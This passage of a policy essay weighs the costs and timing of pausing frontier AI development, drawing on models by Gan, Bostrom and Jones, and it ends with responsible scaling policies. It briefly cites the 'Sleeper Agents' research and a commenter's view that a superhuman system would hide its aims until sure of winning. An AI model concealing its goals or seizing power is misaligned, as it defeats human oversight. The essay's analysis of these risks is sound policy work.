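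How long a country could pause alone depends on how much its rivals copy. In another paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that a rival has less left to copy as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. Let u be the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If the rival was keeping pace until then, the time it needs to catch up is:

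lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A six-month lead lasts about 12 months if copying supplies four-fifths of the rival's progress (u = 4), and about eight months if it supplies half.

In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 per cent. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, including the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Still, they suggest that selection is a weak objection to a pause shorter than the lead. It is a much stronger objection to a longer pause, because the rival overtakes the leader after 12 months in the same scenario.

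AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours starting with American rules partly because Chinese companies would then have less capable models to copy and steal. However, Gan finds that two of its proposed rules, a monthly limit on risk and a delay before companies may use new models for AI research, lower the leader's risk but raise the world's. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when a rival can catch up with systems that are already very capable.

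PauseAI's answer is to make the pause international, track chip sales and punish countries that break the rules. It also says that careless developers could not use the pause to catch up, because nobody could resume until AI was provably safe. This argument holds only if the halt lasts until then and nobody cheats.

If a treaty failed to stop all development, the developers who continued would be governments willing to break a safety agreement, working in secret and without outside checks. They could also catch up faster the longer the pause lasted. Gan estimates that a rival that starts cheating on the first day of a joint pause needs 12 months to match the most advanced systems that existed when the pause began. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because its computing power has kept growing. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project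 would therefore catch one that started on the first day in time, but not one that started a year later.

Better algorithms would also help projects that violate the halt. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calculates from past rates of algorithmic progress that a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow this progress. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous projects for at least a few years, but he is much less confident that it could do so for decades.

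### What safety researchers would lose

Engineers usually make complex systems safe by testing them and correcting the faults they find. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process, and cited as evidence the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. With no general AI system to study, alignment researchers worked mainly on theory and philosophical arguments, and MIRI later admitted that its research had failed. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which people would accept plausible but false ideas because no experiment could refute them.

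The years before 2020 are not a very close comparison for a halt, because the field was tiny then and researchers in a halt would still have today's models. They would lose the chance to study stronger ones, and how much that matters depends on how much more they could learn from those. If MIRI is right that lessons from weaker systems do not carry over to superintelligence, researchers would lose little by not studying the next few generations. But MIRI would then also need to explain what researchers could learn during the halt by studying today's models.

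Restrictions could also slow safety research on the models that remain. Belrose thinks alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Training on human ratings, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful. If officials had to check every safety project for its effect on capabilities, she expects they would slow the work as American drug regulators slow medical research. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research carry the same risk.

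PauseAI would let governments approve some training runs so that researchers could learn from larger systems, provided someone could show that the runs were safe. Carlsmith goes further and thinks the time during a halt should go mainly to alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI. But he warns that international reviewers, some of them working for rival governments, could not judge a new model without seeing how its developers built it, and the methods could then leak to secret projects. A treaty that lets researchers learn more from new models may therefore also give more help to those who break it.

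### Who would control the enforcers

A government doesn't need to own any AI to decide whether AI companies may proceed, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aeroplanes without building them. Carlsmith is not very worried about rules of this kind within one country. There is no neutral authority to apply them between countries. Governments might merge their projects, or one country might use superior military power to stop everyone else. Either way, whoever enforced the halt could also control the most powerful AI. PauseAI opposes a single merged project because greedy or foolish people could take advantage of it.

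Surveillance would be another source of power. Counting chips is already intrusive, and Carlsmith thinks the monitoring needed to be highly confident of finding every secret algorithm project would be much more frightening. The problem gets worse as a halt continues and smaller projects become dangerous. In *AI Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to this whole approach, arguing that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power, and that trying to stop dangerous technology from spreading makes the eventual shock more sudden. He would rather strengthen institutions such as a free press.

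Uncontrolled development could also concentrate power in whichever company or government built superintelligence first. Carlsmith notes that a slowdown might give societies time to prepare checks on that power. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire after a set time. This would help prevent officials from keeping their powers indefinitely, but it could also end a halt before anyone had solved alignment. The AI Futures Project adds that simple limits on computing power, which apply equally to every company, are harder to abuse than individual risk assessments, which a government could use to punish a company it disliked.

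Permanent tyranny would not count as a catastrophe in the sense used here, because people would still be in control, but it might be nearly as bad. If it were equally bad, a 5 per cent chance of tyranny would cancel the benefit for the moderate, who expects a successful halt to lower the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. For the strong pessimist, who expects the risk to fall from 95 to 40 per cent, that chance would have to reach 55 per cent. Concentration of power is therefore a serious objection for the moderate but a minor one for the strong pessimist.

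### Whether enforcement could lead to war

PauseAI accepts that economic sanctions may not be enough and that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". Belrose fears that countries in the pause would be tempted to attack those outside it before the outsiders' research advanced too far. She also expects bitter and possibly violent disputes among the members over when to resume.

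Even without a treaty, rival governments might sabotage each other's AI projects and risk war. But enforcing a treaty would become more dangerous as secret projects became faster. If a rival could reach the frontier in less than six months, leaders would have little time to find out whether an alarm was false or to let sanctions work before deciding whether to attack.

### Which stops could backfire

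| | Pause by one country | Treaty that leaks | Treaty that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Limited, because the frontier keeps moving elsewhere | Yes, and cheats can use it during the halt | Only if chips or algorithms keep improving and the limit ends abruptly |
| Selection of careless developers | Yes, once the pause outlasts the lead | Yes | No |
| Lost learning | Mainly in the country that pauses | Yes, for those who comply | Yes, unless the treaty allows research on stronger models |
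| Concentration of power | Little more than under ordinary regulation | Yes | Yes, and probably more, because enforcement has to be stronger |
| War | Unlikely, unless the country attacks those that continue | Yes, when members discover a violation | Less likely, but members must still be ready to use force |

MIRI wants the treaty in the last column. It says that a long-term moratorium would have to be "lasting, global, and enforceable". Such a moratorium would remove selection and most of the danger from overhang, but it would require institutions strong enough to make concentration of power the main worry.

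Campaigners cannot choose what kind of halt governments adopt. PauseAI expects politicians to compromise, and concedes that a national pause or a badly enforced treaty might be worse than no pause. Its only remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants, which offers little protection once politicians start negotiating. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, although a brief pause is often optimal in his models.

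A campaign for a halt could add a great deal of risk if it leaves only the careful countries bound for years, but it adds almost none if it achieves nothing. A moderate should count this risk in r2, the risk after a failed attempt. Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking for national limits that last no longer than the country's lead over its rivals and tighten only as those rivals accept the same limits.

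## What delay would cost

Even if a halt worked perfectly, people would go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and others who might have become rich would stay poor. Some critics think these losses make a long halt wrong even if it reduces the risk of extinction. Whether they are right depends largely on whether one counts only people alive now or also those who may live later.

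### Counting only people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean that 0.75 per cent of people die, whereas extinction would kill everyone. The delay would therefore save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 to 9 per cent.

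The exact figure is lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have been killed by an unsafe superintelligence. If the risk after the delay is r, the break-even reduction is 0.75 × (1 − r) percentage points. That is 0.68 points when r is 10 per cent, but less than 0.04 when r is 95 per cent. A strong pessimist would therefore think that waiting a year loses almost nothing, since hardly anyone who died during that year would have lived to benefit from the cures.

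A longer halt has to lower the risk by more. If it lowers the risk from r0 to r1, it saves lives as long as the share of today's population that dies while waiting is below:

(r0 − r1) / (1 − r1)

The moderate, who expects a successful halt to cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, could accept a halt during which up to 5.3 per cent of people die, or about seven years of deaths at the present rate. The strong pessimist, who expects a cut from 95 to 40 per cent, could accept up to 92 per cent, so the halt could last most of a lifetime. A moderate who counts only people now alive therefore has little reason to support a halt of several decades.

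These figures assume that superintelligence would end all death at once. If it prevented half of deaths, a year's delay would break even at 0.375 points, and the moderate could accept a halt of about 14 years. If it prevented a tenth, the break-even point would be 0.075 points. New treatments need trials and take time to reach poor countries. Researchers could also develop some of them during a halt, using the AI systems they already have.

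The example counts deaths rather than years of life. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.19 percentage points. If AI could make old people young again, they would lose as much as anyone else by dying, and the figure stays at 0.75. The example also leaves out poverty, other threats to humanity and everyone not yet born.

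### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom also considers only people now alive, but measures their life expectancy. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Unlike Häggström's taxi passenger, the patient will die if he refuses.

In the simplest version, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

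Most supporters of a halt want to build superintelligence later rather than never, so Bostrom's second version is more relevant. In it, the launch can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m1 the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The risk starts at p0 and falls continuously at rate r. (A fall of 10 per cent of its current level each year makes r about 0.105.) The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is:

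(1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

This is how long the risk takes to fall to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r). At that level, waiting any longer would lose as much life to ordinary deaths as the extra safety would save. If the risk starts below that level, launching at once is the best choice in the model. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
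|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but his figure does not follow from his formula. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If safety research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

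The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate, so 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year, over three times the real figure. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the launch level in the second row falls from 19 to 6 per cent. Someone who starts with a 10 per cent risk should then wait almost five years instead of launching at once.

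The best delay also depends on how much people value future years. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year rises from zero to 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay is again zero. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people should usually prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

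He also considers a version in which researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. If such a system already existed, the best pause before using it would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. He summarises his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent".

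### What Bostrom's critics say

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, one reader pointed to a footnote saying that the risk of extinction can be read as the expected share of people killed. If a launch killed 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years. In the simplest version of the model, this scores higher than giving everyone 40 years. Such trades score less well in Bostrom's later versions, which value an extra year less the longer a life already is.

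The best launch date in the model hardly depends on the figure of 1,400 years. Even if successful superintelligence ended death completely, the 9.4-year wait in the table would shrink only to 9.1 years, because a person who dies while waiting loses the same long life as one who dies in a failed launch. Another reader called the figure arbitrary and thought a much larger one would make an immediate launch the model's best option in almost every case. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching.

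A stronger criticism is that superintelligence is not the only route to longer lives. Bostrom considers what would happen if ordinary medicine lowered the death rate, but one of his critics objects that he never estimates how likely this is. The critic calculates that if researchers were on course to slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would do people less harm than a ten-year wait would today. Funding research on ageing could therefore make a long halt much less harmful.

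Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that people now alive care about more than the length and quality of their own lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the paper's moral view as a whole and was only working out what one part of a more plausible view implies. He added that people also love their parents, which is a reason to hurry. Love for parents may balance the concern for children, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom set aside for possible later work.

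### Jones's growth model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to g a year, but each year of using it has a chance δ of ending humanity. People should use the AI until:

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones sets g at 10 per cent. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and people should use the AI until the ratio rises from 6 to 10. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below the current ratio of 6, so they should not use it at all.

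How long the ratio takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. The best choice is then to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At γ = 2, well-being stays below a fixed limit however rich people become. The best choice is then to stop after 4.5 years, with people 57 per cent richer and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

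Poor people should accept more risk, because extra money helps them more. At γ = 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, so they should accept the 2 per cent yearly risk that the average American should refuse. A halt that protects everyone equally from extinction would therefore have the greatest economic cost for the poor, if the wealth from AI would have reached them.

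In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but AI can also lengthen lives. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
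| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or more, a 10 per cent risk is not worth taking even for infinite wealth, but it is worth taking for lives twice as long, because longer life does not lose its value as quickly as money does. The case against delay is therefore much stronger if it rests on preventing deaths than on reducing poverty.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". He also notes that his model leaves out the possibility that people might do better to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk, and he says calculations like his apply once the risk can fall no further. A limit of 29 per cent is therefore no argument against a halt that would cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include pauses. He later found an error in his code, and after the correction a pause is the better choice in some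 cases where it had not been before.

Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, a loss Jones leaves out.

### Counting future generations

In the example of a year's delay, counting future people leaves the 60 million deaths unchanged but makes extinction much worse. If we count another 8 billion people who would live later, the reduction in extinction risk needed to break even halves to 0.375 percentage points. With 99 future generations of 8 billion each, it falls to 0.0075 points (60 million out of 800 billion).

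At that level, the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay matters more than the deaths. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, mentions that a superintelligence could reduce the dangers from engineered diseases and advanced nanotechnology. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the others, and to raise it otherwise. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs the danger from AI against other dangers to humanity. He was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

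Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, that safe superintelligence would remove them, and that only humanity's survival matters. If research lowers the AI risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 1 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in Bostrom's model. Starting from a 10 per cent risk, that means waiting 22 years instead of launching immediately. Someone who counts future generations can therefore support a long halt without sharing MIRI's pessimism, as long as the extra time makes AI safer.

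It is unclear how much the public shares this concern. One commenter on Bostrom's paper cites research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The commenter habryka answers that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people alive today stayed happy. Bostrom replies that governments still spend much more on present citizens. All three could be right, since people can care about humanity's survival without giving future people equal weight.

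### The fear of a permanent halt

Future generations would also lose if superintelligence never came. In Jones's calculations, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only infinite wealth. If AI also doubles the length of lives, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation would benefit.

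That result compares using AI with never using it. A fifty-year halt would deprive the people who died during those years of longer lives. A permanent halt would also deprive everyone who came after them. Concern for future generations is therefore a reason to accept a temporary halt but oppose a permanent one.

Bostrom worries that a pause presented as temporary could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the launch date came, officials might prefer to wait a little longer. Waiting would suit them if they were always young and healthy, and by the time they grew old, younger people would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a strict worldwide halt would remove that competition. He also thinks a halt is more likely to last too long if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence.

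If a permanent halt were as bad as extinction, the moderate should accept a halt only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 5 per cent. The strong pessimist's limit would be 92 per cent. Most people would consider a permanent halt less bad than extinction, since humanity could live well for a very long time without superintelligence. If it were half as bad, the moderate's limit would rise to 11 per cent.

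A later generation could also lift a halt that had lasted too long, but nobody could reverse extinction. One commenter doubts that anything would prevent superintelligence for ever, arguing that civilisation would recover from a disaster and that even a totalitarian government would eventually fall. Bostrom suggests a joint American and Chinese pause for a fixed period, which would make a permanent halt even less likely but could end before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

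## Stopping now or close to dangerous capabilities

A ten-year halt delays superintelligence by ten years whether it begins in 2027 or 2029, so the delay itself is no reason to prefer either date. Starting in 2029 would give people better AI to use during the halt and give researchers stronger models to study. It would also let developers get two years closer to a dangerous system before the halt.

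### Three choices about timing

Governments and companies could agree to stop AI development immediately. They could agree now to stop at a set later point, such as a date or a measured level of capability. Or they could continue development and decide later whether to stop.

People often argue against one of these choices with reasons that apply only to another. A LessWrong post in 2026 argued that pausing as soon as possible is simpler than agreeing to pause in the future and then doing it at just the right moment. A commenter objected that the post had failed to distinguish the three choices, and that one of its reasons favoured agreeing now on a later date. Similarly, the time it takes to prepare a pause is a reason not to put off the decision, but it doesn't count against deciding today to stop next year.

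The same commenter pointed out that nobody can stop all training at once, so even an immediate stop would begin some weeks after the agreement. A promise to stop "as soon as possible" would also let every company delay while claiming to do its best. A fixed date is easier to check, and one company can propose it to another. Anthropic, for example, could promise to end all frontier training by the end of a given month if OpenAI promised the same.

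Naming a date in advance might lead companies to borrow, hire and train as much as they could before it arrived. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that AI companies are divided over safety and that few of their staff would want the disgrace of rushing ahead. But the same staff are taking part in the present race, so this is not very reassuring. Limiting the size of training runs from the day of the agreement would do more to prevent a rush.

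### The case for waiting

*Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate in which Belrose took part, describes a strategy called the surgical pause. The leading developers continue until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for as long as their lead allows. If Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. Alexander notes that we might not know how close the danger is or how large the lead is. Supporters suggest estimating both very cautiously.

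The main reason to wait is that researchers can make better use of a pause when they have stronger models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 and asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. Studying the alignment of such weak models felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He overstates this a little. Anthropic published the "Sleeper Agents" experiment in January 2024, so its researchers must have learned something about concealment from 2023 models. Amodei himself says that his objection no longer applies to slowing down today.

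The researcher Tom Davidson agrees that a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because by then AI could help much more with the problems the pause is meant to solve. He tentatively guesses that this could make the pause ten times as beneficial.

Davidson's opponent in the debate doubted that AI would help where help is most needed, in philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers train models on huge amounts of data or on tasks that give quick feedback, and these fields have little of either. Later models might therefore speed up most other fields more, and might even set these two back by persuading people of bad ideas. Davidson replied that philosophy needs only thinking, not slow experiments, and that models have been fairly good at it so far.

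Davidson's estimate would justify taking a large risk. Let B₁ be the reduction in the risk of catastrophe from a stop that starts now, B₂ the reduction from one that starts later, and m the chance that waiting misses the opportunity, because danger comes first or governments can no longer agree. If governments would agree to stop now, waiting is still better when:

m < 1 − B₁ / B₂

If a later stop is ten times as beneficial as stopping now, waiting is better even with an 85 per cent chance of missing the opportunity. But the factor of ten is possible only if stopping now would remove no more than a tenth of the risk. That may be true of a six-month pause, but not of the halt the strong pessimist considers, who expects it to cut the risk from 95 to 40 per cent. Even a later halt that removed the risk entirely would reduce it by only 95 points, compared with 55 for a halt now, so the strong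 pessimist should not wait if the chance of missing the opportunity is above 42 per cent. For the moderate, who expects a halt now to cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the limit is 50 per cent.

Political support is another reason to wait. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote "Racing to the Precipice", did not sign the 2023 letter. He thought a pause would achieve much more later, and that an early one, especially if voluntary, might use up people's willingness to pause again. He preferred to ask governments for other things, such as the ability to supervise AI companies. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company argued in the 2023 debate that support would grow with the evidence of danger, so a later pause would probably last longer. Companies would also be more likely to accept a later pause, because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

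These arguments are about pauses of limited length. Advocates of a halt don't need to save political support for a second one, though the first must stay popular for a long time. Shulman said he might take a different view of a binding agreement backed by all the great powers.

A false alarm could also discredit the next warning. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, replied that the same people had worried about GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. The blogger accepted that they might be right this time but found the statement hard to take seriously, partly because a pause would suit a company with billions of dollars coming in. One blogger's reaction is very little evidence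 of public opinion, but if a pause seemed to have prevented nothing, opponents of a halt could easily cite it as a reason to dismiss later warnings.

### The case for stopping now

Katja Grace replied to these arguments in June 2026 in a short essay, *AI pause: the case for ASAP*. She claims only that her reasons are at least as likely to be right as the reasons for waiting. She thinks stopping will take a while, and that development would continue into danger in the meantime. She also thinks a first pause would make a second much easier, since many people now oppose the idea only because they think it is impossible. And since nobody can tell how dangerous new models are, she argues that anyone who waits until they are confident of the danger will start too late.

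Some readers complained that Grace did not say what kind of pause she meant. Another took her to be asking people who favour a later pause whether they have a good reason not to pause now, whatever kind of pause they have in mind.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that a pause would become harder as AI approached human ability. Such AI would be worth far more, so companies would lobby harder against stopping. Secret research would also be easier, because one person with the latest model could do work that once needed a team of specialists, leaving inspectors much less to look for. The leading companies would have to choose between a certain loss if they stopped and an uncertain catastrophe if they continued, and Dickens does not expect them to choose rationally.

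Dickens acknowledges that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger might outweigh the companies' money. He hopes that it will, but he does not think campaigners should rely on it. The garage argument also depends on who can use the latest model. A government that stopped development at human level could keep the strongest models away from the public, though it would have to guard them against theft.

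An early stop also leaves more time to catch anyone who breaks the rules, as one of Grace's commenters argued. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, and a secret project keeps up this pace after everyone else has stopped. If the halt begins when AI can do tasks 1/64 as long as a dangerous system could, the project needs six doublings, or 24 months, to reach the dangerous level. If the halt begins when AI can do tasks a quarter as long as a dangerous system could, the project needs only eight months. Inspectors who took ten months to find the project would be in time only in the first case. A secret project would probably progress more slowly, which would give inspectors more time in both cases.

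### Whether a first pause makes a second one easier

If a country can pause twice, it could stop now without giving up a better pause later. Suppose a later pause would be ten times as useful as a pause now. Pausing now would still be worthwhile unless it lowered the chance of the later pause by more than 10 percentage points. If it raises that chance, as Grace expects, the case for an early pause is stronger.

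Her commenters applied this to the Covid-19 pandemic. One thought that countries might now be less prepared for another pandemic than they were in 2020, because lockdowns had made such measures unpopular. Others replied that governments had learned how to produce vaccines quickly, and that a pause in AI development would barely disturb ordinary people. The first commenter concluded that doing something once helps only if people afterwards think it was effective and fair. Another saw about a 50–50 chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely, because it could backfire if it did little to reduce the immediate risk or let China catch up.

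The comparison suggests that what happens during the first pause matters a great deal. A pause in which inspectors learned to monitor data centres and researchers published useful results would set a good precedent, but one that achieved nothing would support the blogger's suspicion.

A reader of Grace's essay made a proposal that avoids much of this dispute. He expects the best time for a pause to be more than a year away, and thinks the main obstacle to one is that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. But he thinks it is urgent to work out how to verify a pause, because governments could then stop much faster. They can build most of what verification requires before a pause begins.

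### How far AI would advance during negotiations

How quickly governments can stop matters because AI improves while they negotiate. If a treaty takes T months and the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every d months, it grows during the negotiations by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

If a treaty took 24 months to negotiate and bring into force, and the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every four months, that length would double six times before the stop began, making the tasks 64 times as long. If models could do two days of a skilled person's work when the talks opened, they could do about half a year's work when the treaty took effect. If earlier preparation cut the 24 months to six, the tasks would become only 2.8 times as long.

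Twenty-four months may be optimistic. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. One of Grace's commenters expects governments to go through at least two rounds of talks and then agree to start two years later. In the 2023 debate, another commenter noted that narrow nuclear treaties between two countries had taken three or four years to negotiate. At 48 months, the factor is 4,096.

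Governments have not begun to negotiate a halt either. The dialogue between the United States and China has no means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

Someone who wants to stop at a particular level of capability can use the formula to work out when talks should start. The table gives the length of the tasks that models can do at that point, assuming the talks take 24 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, working 40 hours a week.

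| Level at which to stop | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 34 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |
| One year of work | 7 hours | 31 hours | 150 hours |
| Ten years of work | 68 hours | 310 hours | 1,500 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model completes half the time has doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic are close to four months. Over two years, these rates would increase the task length by a factor of between 13 and almost 300.

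METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring, at 16 hours or more. At any of the three rates, anyone who wanted to stop at a month of work should therefore have started negotiating before that test. To stop at a year of work, they should have started by about July 2026 if the time horizon doubles every four months, but could wait until late 2027 if it doubles every 196 days.

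METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks, so nobody knows how far today's best models have gone beyond that. If the true figure is twice the estimate, the deadline for starting talks comes only four months sooner at the middle rate, but an error in the doubling time can move it by more than a year. The most serious gap is that nobody has shown what length of task, if any, marks the point where a system could take power. Test tasks have clear goals and scores, so an AI that can do a year of such work might still be unable to defeat people trying to stop it. A system might also become dangerous much earlier if it were unusually good at hacking or persuasion.

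A government could save time by stopping its own companies before a treaty is ready. Several of Grace's commenters pointed out that the US government had just intervened in the release of new models, which suggested that it could act quickly. One thought that telling the large American companies to stop would achieve perhaps 80 per cent of a proper pause, and that officials could work out the details afterwards. Others replied that holding back a release does not stop development. The larger difficulty is that, on Gan's figures, a six-month American lead might run out after about a year, halfway through a 24-month negotiation.

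### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people expect governments to act only after an accident. Liao, speaking about military AI, told VOA that deadly mistakes would continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." He does not recommend waiting for one, and wants officials to work out beforehand how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

A plan that relies on a warning shot needs one that comes early enough and frightens people enough, but these requirements conflict. If a treaty takes 24 months and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the incident has to come from a system that can do tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as the dangerous system could. Such a system is likely to do limited damage, so officials could dismiss the incident, as Amodei fears they will dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face. An incident too terrible to dismiss would probably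 come from a much stronger system, leaving less time to respond.

There might also be no clear warning. One of Grace's commenters argues that a system smarter than people would have good reason to stay quiet until it was sure of winning, unless it feared that someone would build a rival first. But the commenter also thinks less capable systems are already producing "a fusillade of minor warning shots" and that more noticeable ones will follow as companies use more agents.

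Small incidents may still change politics as they accumulate. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of losing control to superintelligence. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it, asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed, and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027". Her statement is evidence of growing concern, but she is only one member of Congress, and it doesn't show that the government is ready to stop.

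### What each side would need to know

To choose a later stopping date with confidence, a planner would have to estimate when dangerous systems will arrive with an error smaller than the time needed to arrange a stop. If a stop takes two years to arrange, an estimate that is off by two years doesn't help unless the planner leaves a margin of at least two years. The planner would also have to know that the stronger models would still be safe enough to use for research, and that companies would still obey an order to stop just after becoming much richer.

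Someone who wants to stop now, rather than close to dangerous capabilities, would need to know that researchers can learn enough from today's models to bring the end of the halt closer, since a halt that starts with weaker models may have to last longer. They would also need some assurance that governments could maintain the halt for those extra years while better algorithms made secret projects cheaper.

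PauseAI tries to do without knowing how close dangerous capabilities are. It follows a rule it attributes to Stuart Russell, that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if it were the shortest possible one. The rule is a good warning against planning for the average forecast, but it does not clearly favour a treaty. If dangerous systems might be six months away, a treaty that takes 24 months would come too late, and the best action would be an emergency order to the companies that could build them.

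## Conditional pauses and responsible scaling in place of a halt

Under a conditional pause, developers stop when tests show that AI has become dangerous, so nobody has to forecast when that will happen. The tests should reveal the danger in time even if dangerous systems are only six months away, and if they are twenty years away, people lose none of the benefits in the meantime. The idea appeals to those who accept that present alignment methods may fail but want evidence of danger before they give anything up.

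### How a responsible scaling policy works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* set out the approach in September 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. A developer names in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous to handle with its current protections, and tests for them as its models improve. If a model has one of these abilities, the developer must have matching protections or stop making its models more capable until it does.

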